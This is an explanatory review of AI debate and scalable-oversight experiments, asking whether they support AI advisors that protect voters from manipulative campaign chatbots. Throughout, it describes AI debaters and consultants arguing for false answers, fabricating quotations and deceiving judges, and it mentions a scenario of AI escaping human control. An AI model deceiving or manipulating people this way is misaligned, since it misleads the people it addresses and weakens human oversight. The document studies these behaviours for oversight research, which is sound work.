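# Do AI debate experiments support AI advisors that defend citizens against manipulation?

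## The hope, and the conditions it depends on

Chatbots built on large language models can argue for a political position in conversation, and some of what they claim is false. Suppose a county is voting on Measure 12, which would let it borrow money to replace old water pipes and repay the loan from a fee on new buildings. A voter asks about the measure using a chatbot run by a campaign against it. The chatbot tells her, fluently and with figures, that the measure raises the property tax on every existing home. A second AI, which works for the voter, reads the exchange, tells her that the claim is wrong and shows her the clause about the fee. Both answers sound confident, and she has to decide which to believe before she votes.

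The second AI is a defensive advisor, which works for a citizen by checking and answering attempts to persuade or mislead them. Research done for a different purpose gives one reason to hope that it would help. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that judges who heard two AI systems argue for opposite answers picked the right answer more often as the debaters became more persuasive. If more persuasive debaters on both sides help judges find the truth in the laboratory, an honest advisor might beat a dishonest persuader outside it.

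### Debate as a way to supervise AI

That experiment belongs to work on scalable oversight, which develops methods for a weaker supervisor, human or AI, to judge the work of a more capable AI. A company that trains a model by rewarding good answers needs someone who can tell good answers from bad ones, and this gets harder as the model comes to know more than its graders. One proposed solution is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI, reads the arguments and picks an answer. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, with no opponent. They may also record a naive baseline, which is the judge's accuracy when given only the question and the possible answers. A voter alone with the campaign's chatbot is in a situation close to consultancy. Adding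 the advisor makes it resemble a debate, and the hope that the advisor can protect her depends on that resemblance.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a game between two agents. Each agent answers a question, and they then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and that agent wins while the other loses. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed every consideration in advance, but she only has to follow one line of argument to its end. Each agent has a reason to steer that line towards the other's weakest point.

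The debate game's usefulness depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues said that only experiment could settle whether this holds in a given setting. Where it does, telling the truth should be an agent's best way to win, and training two agents against each other should push both towards honesty. The related term "truth advantage" means the extra persuasive success an AI has when it argues for the true side rather than the false one. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports preliminary support for the claim, since its models persuaded better when they defended positions that matched their prior beliefs. This support is limited because a model's prior belief can be wrong, and because arguments against the models' beliefs tended to get higher quality ratings in head-to-head comparisons.

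Irving and colleagues used an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to explain why a weak judge might be enough. In the analogy, the human judge is an algorithm $H$ whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the question $q$. Working alone, $H$ can solve the problems in the class P. If a very powerful agent can give it a proof $x$ to check, it can solve the problems in NP, where the answer is yes when some $x$ makes $H(q,x)$ accept. If an opponent can then reply with $y$, the test becomes $\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)$, meaning that some opening statement survives every possible reply. Further rounds add further alternations, and with polynomially many of them the judge reaches PSPACE, the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, suppose Alice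 says how many primes there are up to some enormous number, and how many up to half of it. If her total is false, her figure for one of the two halves must be false too. Bob says which half, Alice splits it again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test without counting the primes. All this assumes perfect play, and Irving and colleagues called it only an analogy. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) pointed out that the original framework let the honest side simulate AI systems for an exponential number of steps, and they designed new protocols in which a polynomial number is enough.

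The 2018 paper reports one measured test, which involved no language. An honest debater and a lying one saw a handwritten digit, each named a digit, and they took turns revealing pixels to a judge, an image classifier that saw only those pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six. The liar could pick misleading pixels but could not fake them, and it had to commit to its false digit at the start. In a version without that commitment, where any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time. A campaign chatbot doesn't have to commit to a claim either, so it can drop one about property tax once someone rebuts it and move on to another.

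Irving and colleagues fixed in advance which debater was honest, and they gave both debaters something the judge could not see. This extra knowledge stood in for the greater intelligence of a future AI that is cleverer than its supervisor. When the hidden material is a source text that only the debaters can read, the set-up is called an information asymmetry.

Debate was designed to train AI systems rather than to help voters. Once training is over, nobody needs to hold the debate, because the trained agent can just answer the question. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the proposal as a scheme for safely receiving advice from highly capable AI, but that advice comes from the same systems that are being supervised. A voter hears the argument live, and her verdict isn't used to train any AI. The campaign has also chosen its side before the conversation starts,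 whereas in the 2018 game both agents pick their own answers and may agree, so the rules don't force either agent to defend a falsehood.

### AI that works for the listener

Writers who worry about AI persuasion started with how to protect citizens. The simplest remedy is to require AI systems to tell the truth, which asks nothing of voters. (Experimenters can impose a version of this, a truth constraint, by instructing an AI persuader to use only accurate claims.) In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) called truthfulness a promising route but doubted how far it would go. A narrow rule against stating falsehoods is more feasible, but it still lets a system mislead people with true statements. A broad rule would cover that too, but nobody yet knew how to make it work. As AI systems grow more powerful, people will also find it harder to verify what the systems tell them, and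 may have to rely on how developers trained them or on other AI systems to check. Copies of capable models also spread, which makes any rule on persuaders hard to enforce. Burtell and Woodside tentatively suggested something like an advisor, an AI that spots deceptive or false language from another AI and notifies the reader. They expected none of the remedies they considered to be airtight.

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines deception in a way that covers true but misleading statements. A person is in "semi-ideal" conditions on a question if she has seen all the relevant publicly available information and has had enough time to think, given how hard the question is. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move her beliefs further from the ones she would endorse in those conditions. Suppose the voter thinks it 70% likely that Measure 12 will fix the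 pipes on schedule, and would say 80% after reading everything and thinking it over. A chatbot that talks her down to 50% has deceived her. So has one that talks her up to 95%, since she is now 15 points off instead of 10. The definition does not depend on whether the chatbot meant to deceive or whether any sentence was false.

This standard differs from those that experimenters normally use. Debate experiments score the judge against an answer key. Persuasion experiments report a persuasion effect, the average shift in belief or attitude on a 0 to 100 scale, compared with people's views before the conversation or with a control group. A persuasion effect shows how far people moved, but not whether they would be glad of it on reflection. Tarsney's standard covers that, but he estimates that assessing a single model this way would take thousands of hours of human work.

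Tarsney therefore wanted to hand much of the job to "defensive systems", AI models that assess what other AI systems write and attach notes giving the missing context. Developers could train them by rewarding notes that bring readers to the views they would have reached after a long inquiry, or by having human evaluators investigate a claim themselves and then score the notes. A government could require the notes by law, though Tarsney would want strong assurance that the training was politically neutral. A non-profit could also offer them through a browser plug-in. He also wanted AI-generated content to carry a record of the model, the prompt and the unedited output, so that a defensive system could check whether someone had told the chatbot to mislead. He thought such a system could withstand a more capable deceiver, because it is generally easier to lead people towards what they would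 believe on reflection than away from it, and because a liar has to work to keep its story consistent while a truthful system is consistent without extra effort, though he added that these advantages are not absolute.

In *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation*, a LessWrong forum post, Davidson (2023) proposed teaching defensive systems to recognise manipulation by producing it deliberately. Developers would optimise one AI, in a secure environment, to convince people of statements already known to be true or false, and let it manipulate them whenever that worked. Another AI would study the transcripts and describe the techniques in terms people can understand. Developers would then train narrow detectors to flag those techniques, and repeat the process with each new generation of models. Davidson acknowledged several weaknesses. A technique may work only in one context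 or be too subtle for people to grasp, and a detector that reads a chatbot's sentences will miss manipulation by omission, such as never mentioning anything good about a group.

Commenters on the post raised other problems. Wei Dai asked what happens on philosophical topics, where there is no agreed list of true and false statements to train on. Lukas Finnveden replied that habits of reasoning that work on checkable questions might carry over to other questions. Dai thought this could help but might not capture everything that matters. RogerDearnaley compared the plan to research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, because success would give advertisers and autocrats potent techniques before everyone else had the defence, and it is hard to teach people to resist a trick without revealing it. Many political questions raise a problem similar to Dai's. A voter can find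 out who pays the fee by reading Measure 12, but no document can settle whether new pipes matter more than a new clinic.

A simpler worry is that the honest advisor may not exist when people need it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has called for individuals to have AI on their own devices that is "explicitly loyal to them". He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which advanced AI escapes human control. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, objected that in one of the scenario's endings nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. In the same thread, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built it beforehand. A county ballot is far removed from superhuman AI, but Yudkowsky's question applies there too, because a campaign has an obvious reason to pay for a persuader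 and it is less clear who would pay for the advisor.

### From debate to advisors

These proposals rely very little on debate experiments. Tarsney calls his defensive systems close relatives of the 2018 proposal and cites its conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But he also notes that his systems may face an AI very different from themselves and may give a single reply that the other side never answers. Davidson instead wants detectors partly so that debates will favour the truth more strongly. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a second AI that privately advises a user. They mention debate as related work but base their case on their own experiment.

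*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion, makes a more direct link. It suggests using a second model to counter a persuasive one and cites debate experiments as some support. It also cites Khan and colleagues' debaters as examples of models that will argue for demonstrably false claims. *ArguMentor* (2024), which presents a tool that shows readers of opinion pieces counter-arguments, cites Khan and colleagues too, but mainly as part of the evidence that language models can change people's minds. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy, even when they held strong prior beliefs. It recommends debate for overseeing AI on such topics but warns that results may differ outside a controlled simulation.

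A few writers have made the connection, or come close to it, without working out what it requires. The inference from "judges do well when two AI systems debate" to "an honest advisor would protect a citizen" holds only if all of the following are at least roughly true.

- Judges who hear both sides find the truth, and find it more often as the debaters improve. Researchers can measure that improvement with an Elo rating, a skill score that they compute from wins and losses, in which the gap between two ratings predicts who wins. The trend need not continue: *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) raises the possibility that the truth advantage shrinks as AI systems become more persuasive.

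- Citizens judge as the laboratory judges did, on questions that have right answers. Irving and colleagues already worried about belief bias, the habit of rating an argument by whether it fits what one believes rather than by its logic. A voter who has hated the county government for twenty years may not be much like a paid participant reading about a stranger's short story.

- An honest side is present, and the citizen hears it. Experimenters can guarantee this by assigning one debater to the right answer and showing the judge both. In ordinary life somebody has to build the advisor, it has to be right, and the voter has to consult it.

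- The two sides have comparable ability and comparable space. In the 2018 proposal both debaters can be copies of one model, and Irving and colleagues warned that a debater who is too strong may tell lies that the other cannot refute. Space matters because of claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims an AI makes in one conversation. An advisor with room for one short reply cannot answer thirty of them.

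- The citizen can check the evidence. Two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. Some experiments deal with this through verified quotes, which are quotations that software has matched to the source text and marked as genuine for the judge. The clause about the fee can do the same work for the voter, provided she has some way to know that it really comes from Measure 12.

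## What the debate experiments found

Five experiments published between 2022 and 2024 provide evidence on whether judges who hear both sides find the truth, and whether they find it more often as the debaters improve. All five take their questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice reading-comprehension questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. To turn a question into a debate, researchers keep the correct answer and a tempting wrong one, and have a person or an AI argue for each. The judge chooses between the answers after a hurried look at the text, or without seeing it.

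### Judges who could look at the story

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 14 experienced writers were hired to argue for right or wrong answers to questions about stories. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three short excerpts from the story as evidence. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a bigger one if the answer was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds with each story. They saw only the story for some questions, the story and the excerpts for both answers for others, and the story, excerpts and arguments for the rest.

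About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had fooled hurried readers and that careful readers considered the best decoy. On those questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the excerpts, and 71.7% with excerpts and arguments, so the excerpts helped but the arguments added nothing to them. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments, some after finding too many misleading. Those 21 were about as accurate as the other workers.

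The arguments may have failed because neither writer had answered the other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. One question asked what an alien ship was mainly concerned with. The correct answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The writer defending the correct answer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters, while the other argued that masters who want their captives intact are probably bounty hunters.

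This time the judges were 16 freelancers, the better half of a group of 32. They had five minutes for each judgement and could abstain. They chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with the story and excerpts, 72.8% after reading the arguments as well, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. These differences are not statistically significant. Bad writing doesn't explain the result, since team members rated a sample and every kind of argument averaged above 7 out of 10. They rated the counter-arguments for right answers a little higher (7.9) than those for wrong ones (7.1), but this difference didn't help the judges choose correctly.

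These judges could check the story for themselves, which may be why the arguments added so little. A voter who has the text of Measure 12 and a few minutes to read it is in much the same position. An advisor that points her to the clause about the fee might help her as much as one that argues about it.

### Human debaters and a hidden story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, let the debaters read the whole story but showed the judge only the parts of the story the debaters quoted. Nineteen people at New York University, 12 of them undergraduates from the debate team, served as both debaters and judges. In each round a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotes. The judge commented, gave a probability for each answer, and then ended the session or asked for another round. In consultancy, a single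 debater had twice the space and argued for an answer that was right half the time.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the sessions were not perfectly matched, because the team added consultancy about four months after it began collecting debates. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed only 3.5% of the story.

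Accuracy understates the harm that a lone consultant did. Each judge received a score of

$$\log_2 p - 0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Someone who says 50% and leaves at once scores −1. The average was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so by this measure a judge would have done better to walk away than to listen to a consultant. The charge for extra rounds accounts for at most about 0.2 of the loss. Most judges who listened to a consultant did find the right answer, but those who went wrong were often confident about it.

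The team also read every session with human debaters in which the judge chose wrongly. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The judge can ask for evidence but has no way to know which passage to ask about, whereas an opponent who has read the story does. This is the main reason to expect an advisor to help. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had overlooked important evidence, and in 33% the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or right after a change of mind, before anyone could reply.

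Michael and colleagues ran the same procedures with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and found no benefit from debate. Judges were right 78% of the time in AI debates and 80% in AI consultancies. When GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, it fooled judges 13% of the time, compared with 40% for dishonest human consultants. If skilled people count as stronger debaters than GPT-4, greater skill raised accuracy in debate from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancy from 80% to 74%. This is only a weak hint of the pattern that Khan and colleagues later reported, because the AI results did not differ significantly from either of the human ones. The judges also started with no opinion on nearly every question, and the team warned that debate might work differently on political questions or with judges who hold strong views.

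To test whether skill helps, researchers need debaters they can improve gradually. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, described such a test at the AI company Anthropic, which used its Claude 2 model for both the debaters and the judge. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's. Training rewarded the argument that persuaded the judge and penalised the other, while the judge learned from the correct answers. By the fiftieth training step, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions had risen from 73.1% to 77.7%. A model that saw only the question and the two answers stayed at about 67%.

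Both the debaters and the judge improved, but the better debaters do not seem to have caused the judge's improvement. Radhakrishnan plotted the judge's accuracy against the debaters' Elo ratings and found no strong relation. He suspected that the models were not yet capable enough to show one. Accuracy did depend heavily on the honest debater's strength relative to the dishonest one's, and training the judge only reduced that dependence. A voter could therefore be misled if their advisor is a weaker model than the campaign's persuader.

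### Selecting for persuasiveness

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did find a relation between skill and accuracy. Their debates also concern a hidden QuALITY story and two possible answers. In each of three rounds, the debaters simultaneously write up to 150 words each. They are told to make a case in the first round, attack the opponent's case in the second and answer the opponent's criticisms in the third. A consultant has 300 words a round, so both kinds of transcript contain at most 900 words of argument. Debaters and consultants can use verified quotes, and the judge is told to trust no others.

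Khan and colleagues produced debaters of different skill by using several models and a technique called best-of-$N$ selection. The debater writes $N$ versions of its argument, and a second model, which has not read the story, picks the version most likely to persuade the judge. With $N = 16$, this resembles a campaign that tests sixteen leaflets on an audience and prints the most persuasive one. The procedure doesn't reward truth, because the second model isn't told which answer is correct.

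The team recruited 30 people as judges and trained them for a week on easier questions, with feedback. It then kept 21, dropping those who disagreed most often with the others or explained their decisions badly. The judges earned 35 dollars an hour and practised stating probabilities that matched how often they were right. In the main test they gave 953 judgements on 47 questions. AI judges worked on the same questions.

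| Judges in the test by Khan and colleagues | Naive baseline | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The naive baseline for people comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, so comparisons with the other figures are approximate. The advantage of debate over consultancy is more certain. It held when human judges read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and, less clearly, when they could question the debaters (p = 0.048). AI judges with a lone consultant did barely better than chance. An AI judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate gave AI judges about 60% of the benefit of reading it.

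Human judges also had a fair idea of when to trust their own verdicts. They were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts on finished debates, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. When they got a debate wrong, the most common cause was again the honest debater, which had chosen its quotations badly in 67% of those debates. An advisor can therefore be truthful and still lose the argument because it shows the voter the wrong clause.

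### How the truth advantage grew

Khan and colleagues measured skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the expected share of debates that the first one wins is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}.$$

Two debaters with equal ratings are each expected to win 50% of their debates against each other. Each debater argues both sides of every question, so its overall rating measures how persuasive it is regardless of which answer is true. Researchers can calculate this rating without knowing the correct answers.

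With an answer key they can also give each debater two separate ratings, $E^C$ for when it defends the correct answer and $E^I$ for when it defends the incorrect one. The gap between them is the truth advantage. When two copies of one model debate, the judge is right exactly when the honest copy wins, so the predicted accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(E^C-E^I)/400}}.$$

If the gap is 100 points, $10^{-100/400}$ is about 0.56, so the honest copy wins $1/1.56$, or about 64%, of the debates. If the gap is 200 points, $10^{-200/400}$ is about 0.32, and the honest copy wins about 76%. The AI judges' 76% in the table therefore corresponds to a truth advantage of about 200 points, and the human judges' 88% corresponds to about 350 points.

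Khan and colleagues ran a tournament of 20 debaters built from four models. Each debater played four opponents over 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. The team then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions, and judge accuracy rose with the debater's overall rating. When Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same debates, accuracy was lower but still rose with the debater's rating. Khan and colleagues called this weak evidence that debate between ideal debaters would favour the truth.

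The quotations debaters used as evidence may be part of the explanation. Stronger debaters used more verified quotations and fewer invented ones. A debater that searches harder for convincing passages should find more of them for the side that the story supports.

Selection had the opposite effect on consultancy. Judge accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive, because selection improved the dishonest consultants more than the honest ones. The team's explanation is that developers had already trained these models to argue well for correct answers. The models argued badly for incorrect ones, so choosing among sixteen drafts could improve their deceptive arguments more. If a campaign's chatbot improves in the same way, a voter who hears it alone will be misled more often and will need the advisor more.

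Consultancy is a weak baseline, though, because the judge hears only one side. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were right on harder questions 65.7% of the time with debate, 56.7% with a single consultant, and 62.0% when they read a separate consultancy for each answer. Much of debate's advantage over a single consultant seems to come from hearing a case for both answers, whether or not the two sides respond to each other.

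In the self-play debates that produced the rising line, the two sides were always equally skilled. The tournament ratings give a rough idea of how unequal skill could affect the results. Averaged over the AI judges, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 selection had a rating of 141, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with the same selection had −60. By the formula, a debater with a 201-point lead would win about 76% of debates. That lead would roughly cancel a truth advantage of 200 points, so an honest advisor that far behind a dishonest persuader would win about half the time.

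### What the human judges saw

AI judges found the truth more often as debaters got more persuasive. The paper's title suggests that people do too, but in the main test people saw only the strongest kind of debater, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 selection, so that test cannot show whether their accuracy rises with persuasiveness.

Khan and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with people as judges. They collected 519 judgements on 32 questions that were not in the main test, argued by two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 selection and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16. People were less accurate with both than they had been with GPT-4-Turbo, as the trend would predict. However, they were about equally accurate with the two weaker debaters, although AI judges had rated GPT-3.5-Turbo 139 points below Claude 2.1, and Claude 2.1 only 62 points below GPT-4-Turbo. The team concluded that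 people and AI models probably differ in what persuades them. The new questions may also have been harder, which could explain some of the drop in accuracy.

Across the main test and the trial runs before it, debaters based on GPT-4 ranged from models that used their first draft to models that chose the best of sixteen. Human accuracy on finished debates stayed between 86% and 92%, and was 88% with the most heavily selected debaters. Questions, prompts and word limits changed from run to run, which could hide a modest trend, but there is no sign of a steep one. The evidence is therefore that human judges reached better verdicts with good debaters than with clearly weaker ones, but nobody has used these data to work out how accuracy changes across the rest of the range of debater skill.

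The debaters were also optimised to persuade an AI judge, whereas a campaign would tune its chatbot on voters' reactions. In the main test, GPT-4-Turbo picked the winning drafts by predicting what an AI judge would like. The choice of audience matters, because when the team used GPT-4-Base to pick the drafts instead, judge accuracy fell and its link with debater skill weakened. The experiment doesn't show whether debate still favours the truth when both sides have learned what persuades people.

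### Quotations, length and rounds

Khan and colleagues tested how much their result depended on verified quotes by removing parts of the debate. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy fell when debaters could argue but had no quotation system, because the dishonest side could lie more easily. Accuracy was much higher when debaters could only quote than when they could also argue, so the arguments helped the dishonest side. This agrees with Parrish and colleagues' finding that people gained from excerpts but not from the arguments about them. In a survey of 16 of Khan and colleagues' human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations.

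Verifying quotations helps only if the judge pays attention to the results. Under the team's early instructions, the AI judge gave fabricated quotations as much weight as real ones. It became sceptical only after the researchers rewrote the instructions to explain the verification system and insist that the judge use it. Software that matches words to a text also cannot detect whether a debater has taken them out of context. For example, the campaign's chatbot could quote Measure 12 accurately on the size of the loan but leave out the clause on who repays it.

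Judges also favored longer arguments. When the team told debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words, the AI judge gave higher ratings to those who wrote more, and it sometimes preferred longer arguments that were worse, so the main experiment had strict word limits. In the single-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues, length also swayed human judges, who were about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for each additional ten words of argument for it. Researchers can remove this advantage with a word limit, but campaign chatbots have no such limit.

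More rounds of debate did not make judges more accurate. When AI debates ran to six rounds, the AI judges did best after one or two. GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate as the debate went on, while the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo got significantly worse. People who could question the debaters between rounds were exactly as accurate as people who read a finished transcript. In consultancy, however, AI judges became more accurate with more rounds, possibly because continued questioning made them less inclined to go along with the consultant. The debate results fit poorly with the theory behind debate, in which every further round of reply lets a weak judge settle harder questions. These experiments support the more modest claim that a judge does better with a case for each side and some genuine evidence, which an advisor might manage in a single reply.

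### What the result depends on

The main limit Khan and colleagues stressed was debate's reliance on verifiable evidence. Without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer is true, and a judge who had not seen the real one could not tell. They expected useful forms of debate to rely on trusted sources or data. They also noted that a few thousand words is a small amount of text. A scientific dispute might involve a whole published literature, and some of a model's knowledge has no source it can quote.

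The debaters' honesty is another limit. Developers had trained all these models with human feedback, which tends to make them honest, and a model assigned the wrong answer often conceded. A judge who hears a concession gets the right answer without weighing the arguments. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing plausible wrong answers and rewriting their prompts many times, but they said it was unclear whether debate would work with models disposed to deceive. Some of the measured truth advantage may therefore reflect a reluctance to lie, which a campaign could try to train out of its chatbot. But reluctance alone doesn't easily explain why the advantage grew as debaters became more skilled. The same selection for skill made dishonest consultants stronger relative to honest ones, so if reluctance alone explained the advantage, dishonest debaters should have gained on honest ones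 too. They fell further behind, which suggests that having an opponent mattered.

Finally, the debaters' only advantage over the judge in these experiments was that they had read something the judge had not. In earlier trials, Khan and colleagues hid nothing from the judge. They had GPT-4 argue both sides of questions from ten standard tests and also judge the result, and debate beat the best of the simpler ways of answering on only one test, TruthfulQA. Claude 2, a less capable model, gained nothing from judging GPT-4's debates. The team thought that Claude 2's poor reasoning was holding it back and that the experiment would be worth repeating with the next generation of models. All these experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, and later researchers have repeated the test with newer models and other kinds of question.

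## Where debate stops helping the judge

The judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment lacked only the story, and a debater could supply the relevant part by quoting it. A voter often needs more than the text. She may have all of Measure 12 and still be unable to work out what the loan would do to the county's budget over twenty years. Debate would then have to help her reason as well as find the right clause, and the evidence that it helps with reasoning is much patchier.

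### Questions with no hidden text

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tried debate on nine sets of two-answer questions, taking 128 questions from each. In three sets, as in earlier experiments, the debaters could read a story, an encyclopedia article or an expert's explanation that the judge could not. Five sets had no hidden text and covered exam questions on many subjects, school mathematics, logic puzzles, very hard science questions, and questions that AI models tend to answer with common falsehoods. The ninth set combined text with images. The debaters and judges were all AI models. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides over three rounds, and the judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three weaker models.

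Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every kind of question. But consultancy is easy to beat, so the naive baseline is a harder test. Debate beat that baseline for every judge except the weakest on questions with a hidden text, but on other questions the result depended on the judge.

| Judge in the test by Kenton and colleagues | Accuracy with debate compared with the naive baseline, text questions with nothing hidden |
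|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Lower |

The team thought Gemma 7B was too weak to benefit much from any argument. Gemini Pro 1.5 had as much knowledge as the debaters, so we can't learn much from its result about weak judges and strong debaters. For the two judges in between, debate helped slightly or not at all. On the image questions, the difference was not significant either (p = 0.11).

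The researchers also read 24 debates that the strongest judge had got wrong. Twelve were logic puzzles, and in eleven of those the judge had made a logical error. Often the honest debater had already pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge failed to use it. The other twelve came from the questions about common falsehoods. In six of those, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing the reading that suited its answer. Failures in the hidden-story debates, by contrast, usually happened because the honest side had missed evidence or chosen it badly. An advisor can find the right objection to a budget forecast and still lose because the voter can't follow it.

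Kenton and colleagues also tested whether stronger debaters lead to better verdicts. They had five debaters of different strength exchange opening arguments and calculated Elo ratings from the results. Every debater did better when arguing for the correct answer. On questions about a text the judge couldn't see, this advantage grew slightly with skill and judges became more accurate. On the other text questions, there was little difference between debaters and no clear trend. A likely reason is that judges rely on debaters more when the debaters are their only source of facts. If so, the rise in accuracy with debater skill that Khan and colleagues found depends partly on the judge having no other source. Letting a debater choose the best of four drafts seemed to raise its rating but didn't significantly raise the judge's accuracy.

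The team also looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it believed rather than one it was assigned, which is closer to how people get AI advice. With a lone consultant, judges were about equally convinced whether it was right or wrong. When a second debater automatically took the opposite side, judges were much better at rejecting wrong answers, but they also accepted right answers somewhat less often. An advisor that disputes everything a campaign's chatbot tells a voter would probably also make her somewhat less likely to accept the chatbot's true claims.

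### What makes a critic useful

Khan and colleagues thought the test without a hidden text was worth repeating with better models. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, ran a version of it with models from 2025 and 2026. They used 976 competition programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require the solver to infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. A strong model wrote an answer and argued for it. In the debate condition, the same model also acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer. A weaker model, the judge, then decided whether the answer was correct. The comparison condition had no critic, so the judge heard only a consultant arguing for the answer it had chosen. This comparison is fairer than the usual one because the consultant doesn't have to defend an answer it thinks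 is false.

The team scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising incorrect ones. A judge that approves every answer therefore scores badly, even if most of the answers are correct.

| Debater and judge in the test by Elasky and colleagues | Task | Solved by debater alone | Solved by judge alone | Change in judge's score with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
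| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

When the judge got simpler instructions, the gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points, which the team considers the safer estimate. In the three successful pairings, most of the improvement came from judges approving wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. They rejected right answers about as often as before.

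Elasky and colleagues traced the difference between the pairings to two conditions. First, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is a different skill from solving the problems. Every debater in the table solved more problems than its judge, yet in the two unsuccessful pairings the critic was no better than the judge at marking an answer right or wrong. Second, the judge must check what the critic tells it. The team reviewed transcripts to see whether judges had worked through the answer themselves before reaching a correct verdict. In the successful pairings they nearly always had, with or without a critic. With a critic, the gpt-oss judge summarised the disagreement instead of testing it, and had worked through the answer in only 16% to 31% of the cases reviewed, compared with 67% to 82% without one.

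In each successful pairing, the judge's score came within 3 points of the critic's. A judge with a good critic is therefore about as reliable as the critic, and it repeats the critic's mistakes too. Judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases, so later rebuttals almost never changed the outcome. The drop in checking suggests that a voter who gets a second opinion from an advisor may stop reading the measure herself.

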